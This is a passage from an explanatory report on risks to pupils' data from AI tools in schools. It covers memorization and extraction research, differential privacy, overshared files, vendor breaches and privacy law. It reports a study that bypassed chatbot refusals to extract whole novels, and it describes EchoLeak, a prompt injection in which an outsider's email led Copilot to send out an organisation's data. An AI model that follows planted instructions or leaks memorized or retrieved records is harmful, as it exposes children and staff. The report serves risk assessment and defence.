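Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the standard test in *Extracting books from production language models*. Researchers take a 100-token passage that they know the model trained on. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model reads and writes. The researchers show the model the first 50 tokens and count the passage as extracted if the model continues with the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are roughly 35 to 40 English words, so a short behaviour note would be just about long enough for the test.

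Researchers often run this test with the model set to choose the most probable token every time, which gives a plain yes or no. Most assistants choose partly at random, so the same prompt can bring different replies. The chance of one exact 50-token passage is then the product of the chances of its tokens:

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

If the model gives each correct token an 87% chance, *p* is 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.001. Somebody who asks once will almost certainly not see the passage. Somebody who asks *n* times misses it every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

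1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of revealing the data, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%, and with 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. A program can send thousands of prompts cheaply, so a school that asks a chatbot about a pupil once and gets nothing back has little evidence that the pupil's data can't be extracted.

A model can also complete a text correctly without having memorized it, just as most people could finish "Please do not hesitate to". *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens 7.54% of the time on Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84% of the time on comparable passages it could not have seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions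 were therefore probably good guesses.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. To apply it to the behaviour note, a researcher would need *N* similar notes that the model had never seen, perhaps about invented children, and would measure how probable the model finds each one. Then

p-value = (1 + number of unseen notes that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (*N* + 1)

If the real note scores higher than 99 invented notes the model has never seen, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that a note the model had never trained on would score that well at most 1% of the time. The test's reliability depends on how closely the invented notes match the real one, so they should sound like this teacher's. A high p-value doesn't prove the note is safe, because another prompt might have brought out the text.

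Some text passes this test but could not realistically be extracted. Cooper and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that on certain books a 50-token passage with a probability just above 10⁻²⁷ was too probable to be explained by guesswork. At that probability, someone who sent a billion prompts a second would need about 30 billion years for a 63% chance of seeing the passage. They therefore call text extractable only if the model has demonstrably memorized it and is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

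### From a phone number to whole novels

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues began testing neural networks for unintended memorization in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). In 2021 they attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and, according to Brown and colleagues, recovered a person's full name, address and phone number, which a software developer had posted on the web as contact details. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they extracted hundreds of exact training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues reported that extraction rises steadily with model size and with the number of times a text appears in the training data.

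GPT-2 was a research model that would continue any text. Later chatbots had extra training to refuse improper requests, but Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that this training did not stop the chatbots from revealing memorized text. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, a simple, repetitive attack made earlier versions of ChatGPT output training text word for word.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether four commercial models would reproduce whole books in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel in long, nearly exact passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards, but Gemini and Grok complied without this step. The researchers told the companies in September and waited 90 days before publishing, after which the procedure still worked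 on some of the systems.

Although the providers have since replaced these models, the experiment is still good evidence that a school should not rely on safeguards to hold back text that a model has memorized. It is much weaker evidence that a model will have memorized a letter home. The researchers chose books that an open model was already known to have memorized, and even so, most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than a tenth of the text. A famous novel appears on the web many times, in copies, extracts and quotations, whereas the behaviour note might appear in the training data only once.

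### A child mentioned once

The best evidence on texts that appear once comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. To this text they had added passages from books, conversations, and biographies of invented people with birthdays, universities and email addresses. They randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. This let them isolate the effect of repetition, which is impossible when nobody knows how often a text occurred.

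The study tested four membership inference attacks on the biographies in its largest model. It scored each attack by how reliably it ranked a biography from the training data above one that was not there, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when a biography had appeared once, 0.63 to 0.69 when it had appeared four times, about 0.9 at 16 appearances, and almost exactly 1 at 64.

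Better attacks on single mentions exist, but they take a lot of computing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used one that required training more than 4,000 comparison models, some with the text in question and some without it, to learn what difference the text makes. When a model had gone through its training data once, which is common for large models, the attack never reached 0.7. It scored 0.62 on a small model trained once on its whole dataset and 0.744 on the same kind of model trained twice on half the data, so even a second reading made a clear difference.

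These results favour the fourth premise. If the behaviour note appeared once among the trillions of tokens a large model was trained on, an attacker who already had a copy could hardly tell that it was in the training data, and extracting the note without a copy would be even harder. Wei and colleagues also found that the same text leaves a weaker trace in a model trained on a larger dataset. By the end of training, the model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter.

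Text used near the end of training leaves a stronger trace in a model, and a company may well use customers' conversations late, to refine a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A privacy policy that allows "training" does not usually specify the stage. If the teacher's chats are used in a small, late round, the single-mention figures from *Hubble* understate the risk that the model memorizes them.

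A note that a teacher pasted once may also appear more than once in the training data. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies bots trained on conversations, and finds that their training data repeats itself because developers often turn each reply into a separate example that includes everything said before it. If the teacher asks for a gentler letter, then a shorter one, then a version in Spanish, her note could be in three examples. The paper's attack recovered hundreds to thousands of the structured records that such bots build up as they talk to customers.

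Removing duplicates from the training data helps only with copies that are nearly identical. Wei and colleagues trained some models on different paraphrases of the same biography instead of exact copies. People could still extract the details from those models. When a biography was repeated many times, questions that gave only the person's name worked better on the larger paraphrase model than on the one trained on identical text. The teacher's note, the counsellor's summary and the secretary's email would describe the girl in different words, so no search for duplicates would connect them.

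If the training data stays the same, a larger model needs fewer repetitions to memorize a text, as Wei and colleagues saw when they compared their one-billion-parameter and eight-billion-parameter models. But Hayes and colleagues found no steady effect of size when they gave larger models proportionally more data, as commercial developers tend to do. Language may matter too. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites work in which models memorized more text in languages with little training material than in related languages with more. A note in a family's home language could therefore be at greater risk than one in English.

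A provider that had trained on the note by mistake would struggle to remove it. Wei and colleagues tested three "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model so that it loses particular texts, on half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times. None removed the targeted texts without also damaging what the model had learned from the other half. The provider could train a new model without the note, but that is expensive and doesn't affect copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

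### Models trained on a small collection of records

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of text, such as a hospital's notes or a district's letters. Children mentioned in this text lose much of the protection against memorization that a single mention in the original training data would give them, because the collection is small, the model trains on it last and may go through it several times, and the same people appear in it repeatedly.

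Early results from medicine were mixed. Brown and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eric Lehman and others of a model trained on hospital notes. When the model produced a sentence containing a patient's name, it also included one of that patient's real conditions more than 4% of the time. But many hospital patients have the same few conditions, so a model that named common ones at random would often be right. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same study as finding no meaningful leak.

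Later researchers tested newer models, often by giving them the start of a patient's note and checking whether they could finish it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) used the records of 13,000 emergency department patients at Yale New Haven Health. Ronaghi and colleagues object that a realistic attacker rarely has the start of the note. A relative, a neighbour or a clerk is more likely to know a few ordinary facts about the patient.

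They therefore tested what such people could learn. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters, in three passes over 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices across the United States. The notes covered 26,948 patients, about 14 notes each, with names left in. The researchers then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, had it write that patient's note, and checked whether the note correctly disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including depression, HIV and a past abortion.

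To distinguish memorization from inference, they did the same for patients of similar age and sex whose notes were not in the model's training data. If the model infers depression from a patient's age and occupation, it should do so equally well for both groups. If it does better for patients in the training data, the difference must come from their own records.

| What the attacker knows | Average score for the six diagnoses (0.5 is guessing) | Advantage over patients not in the training data |
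|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, with the name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor's name, practice location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The five facts in the last row are not medical, and anyone who has seen an appointment reminder could know them. With these facts, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained text copied from the patient's real notes, drawn on average from nearly three different notes. When the model attributed an abortion or HIV to a patient, it was usually right, scoring 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These scores cover only outputs that mentioned the condition, and many did not, so an attacker would often have learned nothing about it.

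Ronaghi and colleagues also found that a lot of the copied text was harmless. Of the tokens that matched a patient's notes, 36% were standard wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have. Almost half of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. But when a passage was both revealing and specific to one patient, it often recurred in that patient's own file, because doctors copy old text into new notes. A counsellor who starts each term's summary from the last one would similarly repeat revealing details in a pupil's file.

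The experiment is close to a worst case. The researchers kept the names, chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and did not give the model the further training that makes a chatbot refuse improper questions. A district that removed names first would do better, though the girl's file contains many other details that could identify her. Nobody has published a comparable test on school records, but the conditions are similar. A pupil's file grows by a few documents a month, staff reuse old paragraphs, and her name, birth date, school, counsellor and last meeting date could all be on one letter at home. Her parents are separating, and a relative on either side who wanted to know what she had told the counsellor would have all the information required in the last row of the table.

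### Who can put questions to the trained model

In the formula for repeated attempts, *p* depends on how the company trained the model, and *n* depends largely on who can use it. If a company trains its public chatbot on what teachers enter through personal accounts, anyone who can open the chatbot, including a classmate, can ask it about the girl. The school's rule limited who could enter the note, but it doesn't limit who can question a model the company later trained on it.

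A huge audience does not make up for a tiny *p*, though, because 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *n* × *p* when *p* is very small. Suppose the chance of extracting the note's exact wording were 10⁻²⁷, the figure at which some of the book passages just counted as memorized. If a billion people each sent a thousand well-aimed prompts, the chance that any of them would see that wording would be about one in a thousand trillion. The true figure for a behaviour note is unknown, and a loose retelling would be more probable than the exact words. Still, if the note is in somebody's training data, the safest case is probably a single mention in the data of a very large model.

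The result is different for a model that a district has fine-tuned on its own files. If *p* is 0.001 for that model, and ten employees each send a hundred prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see the passage. Restricting such a model to staff protects children, because opening it to pupils and parents would give access to the people with the most reason to be curious about one another. A district that trains a model on pupils' records should keep outsiders away from it, and New York and Los Angeles could cite this as a good argument for a staff-only deployment.

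Staff are not all entitled to the same records, however. Under Denning's rule about mixed information, a model trained on both counselling notes and attendance records should be open only to people who may read both. An assistant that looks up files can check each employee's permissions before opening one, but a trained model's parameters mix everything it learned, so anyone who can send it a prompt draws on all of it. A teacher or the employee who orders the school lunches would have the same access as the counsellor.

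An education company might train one model on records from many districts and sell it to all of them. Every user would still be a school employee, so each district could truthfully describe the tool as staff-only. Even if the girl's teacher were careful and her district strict, a teacher in another state could still get the model to reveal part of the girl's story. The risk is greater if a developer trains a model on the records and then publishes its parameters, because anyone could run it privately, with no logs or limits on prompts, and the developer could not recall it.

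### Differential privacy and whose data it covers

Developers can also limit what a model memorizes while they are training it. The strictest method is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record from the training data will not change the result much. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one record, let *A* be the training procedure, and let *S* be any set of models that it might produce. Then *A* is ε-differentially private if, for all such *D*, *D′* and *S*,

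Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, much as in Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test, and larger values allow a larger difference.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text, but an unusual text can change them much more. To make training differentially private, developers limit how much each text can contribute to an adjustment, then add random noise to the total. The model can still learn common patterns because thousands of texts shift the parameters in the same direction, but the noise hides the effect of a single unusual note.

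In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained in this way from the beginning. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give its guarantee as ε ≤ 2, with a second number, δ, that allows the bound to fail by a margin of about one in ten billion. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about two pages of text. They explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model will answer questions much as if it had never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it.

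The guarantee therefore protects sequences, so a person gets its full benefit only if everything about them is in one sequence. Brown and colleagues note that for a group of *k* records the guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε. Suppose a model trained without any text about the girl would have a one-in-a-million chance of stating that she takes medicine. The table gives the highest chance the guarantee permits when text about her is in the training data. It leaves out δ, which is too small to affect these figures.

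| Sequences that mention her | Largest permitted increase | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e², about 7.4 times | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | e⁴, about 55 times | 55 in a million |
| 5 | e¹⁰, about 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 7 | e¹⁴, about 1.2 million times | No limit |

These are upper limits, and Brown and colleagues note that real leaks are usually much smaller. But a child whose teacher, counsellor and school secretary all write about her could easily appear in more than five sequences. Even one document can weaken the protection further if it is repeated in the training data, because each repeat counts as a separate sequence. In VaultGemma's technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain that Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three.

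Google's team tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, on about a million samples from its training data. The standard test detected no memorization, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that random samples were an easy test because most would have appeared only once. They instead used 14,460 sequences that each occurred at least five times in a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and 9.8% when it had five tries at each. A comparable Google model without differential privacy completed 10.9% and 13.6%.

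Diwan and colleagues did not test VaultGemma on a matched set of sequences that could not have been in its training data, so some of the 7.6% may be the good guesses that Cooper and colleagues warn about. They also could not check which of the sequences Google had trained on. Their result does not contradict the guarantee, which is much weaker for repeated text. For a school, this means that training with differential privacy gives a pupil with a thick file, who has more to lose, less protection than a pupil with one detention.

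Developers can choose a larger record. Under user-level differential privacy, the record is everything one user wrote. Brown and colleagues consider this closer to the original idea, but they show why it fails for conversation. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves her divorce in Bob's messages to Charlie. The girl is worse off than Alice because she wrote nothing. The users of a staff tool are the teacher and the counsellor, so user-level protection would hide whether the *teacher's* text was in the training data. If five staff members wrote about the girl's medicine and her parents' separation, her protection would weaken with each of them.

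The ideal record for the girl would be everything anyone wrote about her. Brown and colleagues doubt that anyone could draw that boundary in ordinary language, since a message asking who is getting custody also reveals a divorce. The boundary is easier to draw in a school, which already files many documents under a pupil's name or number. Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level protection where data is clearly linked to people, and a district could adapt the idea by treating each pupil's whole file as one record. This would protect the girl far better than treating each sequence as a record, but it would not fully protect the boy from lunch, who appears in her file as well as his own.

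Differential privacy also makes models worse. On a test of general knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11, compared with 40 for a similar Google model without differential privacy. Google's team puts VaultGemma's overall quality at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma's written answers to science questions averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary model. Few teachers would choose such a model to draft letters when a much better one is easily available, and some would go back to their personal accounts.

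A district could largely avoid this drawback by starting with a strong model trained without differential privacy and applying the technique only when it fine-tunes on pupils' files. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that people may then wrongly think the whole model is private, because the guarantee does not cover the web text from the original training. The girl's swimming result would stay as exposed as before, but differential privacy would protect her counselling notes if the district counted her file as one record and chose a small ε. A district that only wants kinder letters home could more easily use a model that nobody has trained on its pupils' data.

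## How data leaks from tools that only staff can use

A model can reveal pupils' records it was never trained on if an application fetches them and puts them in the prompt. The school office's assistant does this whenever the secretary asks it a question. Staff log-ins only control who may ask questions, and the answers can draw on every mailbox, folder and database that the assistant can search. The log-ins therefore do not by themselves establish the fifth premise of the argument for staff-only tools, that outsiders cannot reach the data another way.

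Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. According to Microsoft, when an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the organisation's emails, chats and documents for relevant text and sends that text to the model along with the question. The search covers only what that employee has permission to open. Employees therefore gain no new rights, but they can now search everything that anyone has ever allowed them to read, including files they didn't know existed.

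### Files that too many people can open

Suppose the counsellor saves her notes on the girl in a shared folder before a meeting, creates a link that works for all staff, and forgets to remove it afterwards. For two years this does no harm, because nobody else knows the file is there. Then the school gives all its staff an AI assistant, and a new lunch supervisor asks it what she should know about the fifth grade. The answer mentions the girl's medicine and her parents' separation. The supervisor has broken no rule, and the assistant has used only files she had permission to open.

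Some companies had this problem soon after they bought Copilot. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* quotes a 2024 press report about IT departments that had opened internal systems, such as HR software, to everyone because choosing individual users was too much trouble. This mattered little until Copilot made the information easier for ordinary employees to find. Some customers then discovered that employees could use it to read an executive's inbox. Very few customers may have been affected, but schools share files just as carelessly.

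Microsoft lists several common reasons why too many people can open a file, including old sharing links, folders whose permissions no longer match those of the folder above them, and a built-in group that contains everyone in the organisation except outside guests. It gives administrators reports on such files and a tool for finding abandoned sites and archiving them before Copilot can bring up their contents. These help only if somebody reads the reports and acts on them, and a primary school may have nobody with the time.

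In their classification of privacy incidents, Mireshghallah and Li describe the person who sees data leaked through a connected assistant as a malicious outsider. In a school, that person could just as easily be a colleague who means no harm. A colleague is also more likely than a stranger to know the student whose data leaked, and might have a child in her class.

A corrected permission may not take effect at once. Some assistants periodically copy, or sync, an organisation's files into their own index. In May, Microsoft (2026) asked Copilot and several rival tools to summarise the same file under different conditions. It found that the syncing versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise applied the permissions the file had at the last sync. If the counsellor removed her link at ten o'clock, such an assistant could keep answering from her notes until the next sync. Microsoft also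 found that some rival tools did not apply its policies for blocking sensitive files. It competes with these companies and designed the test itself, so the comparison deserves some suspicion, but the delay follows from how syncing works.

### Drafts that tell the wrong person

An assistant with correct permissions can still disclose too much, because permissions depend on who is asking, not on who will read the result. Suppose the girl's father emails the office to ask who is collecting her on Thursday, and the secretary asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant finds a message from the girl's mother and writes that the girl's aunt will come because her mother has a solicitor's appointment that afternoon. The secretary was entitled to read all of this, but the father was not. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient makes the flow inappropriate, even though the sender is allowed to have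 the information.

A careful secretary would delete the second half of the sentence. It is hard to guess how often a busy one would miss it, but a school could at least measure how often the assistant writes such sentences by filling a test mailbox with messages about invented families, asking the assistant for many replies, and counting those that contain something the recipient should not know.

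The school would have to check many replies because, as with attempts at extraction, a few clean results prove little. Suppose one draft in 500 discloses too much. A trial of 100 drafts would have a (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, chance of finding no problem. The school would need roughly 1,500 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet an office that sends 30 replies a day would produce about 11 such drafts over a 180-day school year.

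### Instructions in an outsider's message

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them. This can work because the model receives the secretary's question, the provider's standing instructions and the fetched emails as one stream of text. A secretary who opens a stranger's letter saying "send me the register" knows that it isn't an order from the head teacher, but models are much less reliable at making that distinction.

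The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, a single email from an outsider could cause Copilot to send out an organisation's data. The attacker needed no account, and the employee did not have to click on anything (a "zero-click" attack). The attack had to get past several defences, including a filter Microsoft had built to catch such messages.

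Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), Microsoft had fixed it by June 2025 without customers having to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack was possible, but not that it caused harm.

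Copilot's permission rules did not prevent the attack, because the employee was entitled to read the files and Copilot was acting for her. The attacker in effect used her permissions, so the attack would have worked even if the list of users had been perfect. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports the researchers' objection that an email with no privileges should not be able to connect with privileged data. Their objection is about information flow of the kind Denning wrote about.

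Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had seen similar attacks in a dozen products. He says the danger arises when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from malicious outsiders, and a way to send data out. The office assistant has the first two even if every pupil's account is removed, because the mailbox holds absence notes and allergy forms, and the school publishes its email address so that anyone can write to it.

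The school has the most control over how data gets out. It could let the assistant draft messages but not send them, and block it from loading or displaying links to outside websites. The secretary would then have to press "send" herself, which takes a few seconds per message, and preventing a leak would still depend partly on how closely she reads. The other two conditions are harder to remove. Most of the office's messages come from families, so an assistant that ignored all messages from outside the school would be of little use, and it needs to read pupils' records to tell her who is absent.

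### Faults in the product

Organisations can also label particular emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. This protection failed in January 2026. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed the problem on 21 January and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

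The fault was less serious than some headlines suggested. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by WFMD that the fault concerned emails the user had written, so the user already knew what was in them. But people usually reply above the message they are answering, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent threads presumably include incoming emails too. It adds that Microsoft has deployed a fix.

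For a school office, the quoted messages matter most. If the secretary answers the mother's email about the girl's medicine and labels her reply confidential, her Sent Items folder contains both the reply and the quoted email. During the fault, Copilot could have summarised them for her despite the label. The summary alone would not have told anyone new about the medicine, but she could have pasted it into an email, forgetting that part of it was confidential. The school would also have been mistakenly telling parents, in good faith, that it kept such messages away from AI.

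A careful review beforehand might not have helped. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, had the consultancy Privacy Company review the education version of Copilot that can search internal documents in September 2025, four months before customers noticed the fault. According to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), Microsoft had reduced the four high risks found in an earlier review, and 2 medium and 9 low risks remained. Such a review can assess a product's design and terms, but it can't rule out a mistake in later code.

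### Break-ins at the companies that hold the data

Even if the school's assistant works perfectly, someone can steal the data from the provider or a subprocessor. PowerSchool, whose software stores pupils' records for schools in several countries, learned of such a theft on 28 December 2024, when it received a ransom demand by email. The attacker had used a technical support subcontractor's log-in and run a script that copied the student and educator tables from school boards' systems (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *Privacy Complaint Report*, 2025). The breach affected about 3.86 million people in Ontario. PowerSchool's investigators could not determine how the attacker had obtained the log-in.

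According to the law firm Lerners' *IPC Rules*, many of the schools' systems had switched on an "always on" setting for remote maintenance, which gave support staff unrestricted access at any time. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) recommends opening remote access only when a specific problem requires it. This restriction would have helped a lot, but it applies to a supplier's technicians, whom schools can easily overlook when deciding who may log in.

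PowerSchool paid a ransom in or around January 2025. In May, the attacker demanded money from the Toronto and Peel school boards for the same data. A Massachusetts college student later received four years in prison for hacking a company that served school systems. That case involved a threat to leak the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, including medical information and home addresses. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025) does not name the company, but the description fits PowerSchool.

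The Ontario commissioner also found that some boards had collected too much data and kept it far longer than they needed to, which gave the attacker more to steal. Old prompts in a provider's logs also add to what an attacker could steal.

Attackers have since broken into several other companies that schools rely on. The largest breach was of Canvas, an online classroom owned by Instructure. It accounts for nearly 80% of the 343 million people affected by reported American breaches in the first half of 2026, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). That share relies on a Wisconsin listing of 275 million users, the same number the attackers claimed, so the true number may be lower. *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026) describes the theft of exam records from the Educational Testing Service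 (ETS). Attackers also breached Frontline Education, which sells administrative software to school districts. *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports how many people that breach affected, and *Frontline Education Data Breach Impacts Over 1.3 Million* (Arghire, 2026) explains its cause.

| Company and date | How the attackers got in | Whom the breach affected |
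|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool, December 2024 | A support subcontractor's log-in | About 5.2 million people in Canada, and many more elsewhere |
| Instructure (Canvas), April 2026 | Its free accounts for teachers | 275 million users, by one state's listing |
| ETS, May to September 2026 | An account on a file-transfer site | Every pupil in a California public school since 2023, and some who left earlier |
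| Frontline Education, August 2026 | A flaw in another company's software | More than 3 million school district staff and students |

The data stolen from PowerSchool, Canvas and ETS came from ordinary databases and message systems, not from AI tools. The thefts are therefore stronger evidence of how well schools' suppliers guard data than of how well AI providers do, and AI providers' security may be better. But a school that connects an assistant to its mailbox adds at least one company, and often several, to those that hold its pupils' records. If the assistant keeps its own index of the mailbox, that index is another place from which someone could steal absence notes and allergy forms.

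If the girl goes to school in Los Angeles, the ETS breach exposed her data. Hackers spent almost four months copying names, addresses, dates of birth, disability status and test results. The district's AI ban began partway through and did not protect her. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy says recent breaches have also exposed the personal information of more than a million New York City pupils, despite the city's system for vetting vendors.

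The attackers who broke into Canvas came in through accounts meant for teachers, which weakens the argument that staff log-ins keep outsiders away. Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* traces the break-in to a flaw in the company's Free for Teacher service. The attackers took usernames, email addresses, enrolment data and messages. Teachers commonly used these free accounts outside any system their school managed, as some now do with personal AI chatbot accounts.

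### What fewer accounts prevent

Opening AI tools to pupils would increase some of these risks, as supporters of the bans could argue, because each new account adds a password that someone could steal. After the Canvas breach, the US Department of Education's Federal Student Aid office urged schools in its *Technology Security Alert* (2026) to require a second proof of identity, such as a code, on student accounts as well as staff ones. That is harder to arrange for a ten-year-old without a phone.

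How much a stolen account matters depends on what it can open. Suppose a school has 500 pupils, and every account has a 1% chance of theft each year. A pupil's account opens only that pupil's records, while the secretary's opens everyone's. The expected number of pupils exposed each year is then

- through all the pupils' accounts: 500 × 1% × 1 = 5
- through the secretary's account: 1 × 1% × 500 = 5

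Closing all 500 pupil accounts would reduce the expected exposure by as much as making one secretary's account impossible to steal. If children's passwords were three times as easy to steal as hers, their accounts would add 15 children to the expected exposure, and closing them would do more good than protecting hers. Even when the averages are equal, a stolen secretary's account exposes the whole school at once, while a stolen pupil account exposes one child.

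The bans also apply only to AI accounts. PowerSchool lets schools give pupils and parents access to its records system, and a district that uses this feature still has to protect their passwords.

A pupil with an account could also try to get the assistant to reveal a classmate's records. Staff-only access prevents this, but so does giving pupils an assistant that can't access the records. A chatbot that helps with fractions doesn't need to search the office mailbox. The risk arises mainly where pupils and staff share a tool connected to school data and the school relies on permissions to control what each group can see.

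The ban probably helps the girl most if her provider has a data breach, because there would be no chatbot conversations of hers to steal. The stolen Canvas messages covered seven years, according to the University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026), and the university reminds students not to send confidential health information through the system. A child who talked to a school chatbot from the age of ten would leave a similar archive by the time she finished school.

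Pupils without an account can still supply text that the assistant reads. If a teacher uploads an older class's essays, one of them could contain instructions that a pupil hid there as a joke or to get a better mark. If the assistant can also search the class's records, those instructions could cause it to leak them, just as instructions in a stranger's email could. The teacher can avoid most of the danger by using a grading tool that reads one essay at a time and has no access to anything else.

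## Which laws protect a person whose data someone else enters

The sixth premise of the argument for staff-only tools is that law and contract hold the provider to its promises. A law can do that for the behaviour note only if it covers the note. Some children's privacy laws apply only when children use a service, while others protect information about a person, whoever typed it. If a school closes its pupils' accounts, a law about children's services may therefore stop covering the data, but laws about pupils' records or personal data still apply.

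| Law | What brings it into play | Does it cover a note that a teacher pastes? |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), US | A child under 13 gives information to an online service | No |
| Children's Code, UK | Under-18s are likely to access the service | No, if only staff can open it |
| Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, California | A company designs and markets the service for schools | Yes in a school platform, no in a general chatbot |
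| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), US | A school with federal funding keeps a record about a pupil | Usually |
| Education Law 2-d, New York | A company receives data from pupils' records under an agreement with the school | Yes, in a tool the school has contracted for |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU, and its UK version | An organisation handles information about an identifiable person | Yes |

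American hospitals have a records law of their own, HIPAA, which covers a patient's data whether the patient or a doctor uses the software.

### The American rule on children's online services

COPPA, a 1998 federal law, requires commercial websites and apps to tell parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and other services whose operators know they are dealing with a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule and enforces it.

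FTC staff write in guidance for businesses that "COPPA only applies to personal information collected online from children", not to information about children that comes from parents or other adults. They say the same of photos of children uploaded by teachers, coaches and relatives, because the rule "does not cover information collected from adults that may pertain to children". The exception is a service aimed mainly at children, which has to assume that anyone uploading a photo is a child.

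These answers are the staff's views and do not bind the Commission. They describe an older version of the rule, though the FTC's *Children's Privacy* page still links to them. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which amended the rule, keeps the wording they rely on, defining collection as "the gathering of any personal information from a child by any means". The FTC explains there that a company has not collected personal information under the rule if it learns a visitor's age from another company rather than from the child.

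COPPA protects what a child types about other people. If the girl told a classroom chatbot why she threw the boy's lunch on the floor, the rule would cover his details as well as hers, but it would cover neither child if her teacher told a staff assistant the same story. OSSE notes in its model policy for staff that AI tools handling identifiable information must comply with applicable laws, and lists both FERPA and COPPA, but usually only FERPA will apply to text that staff type.

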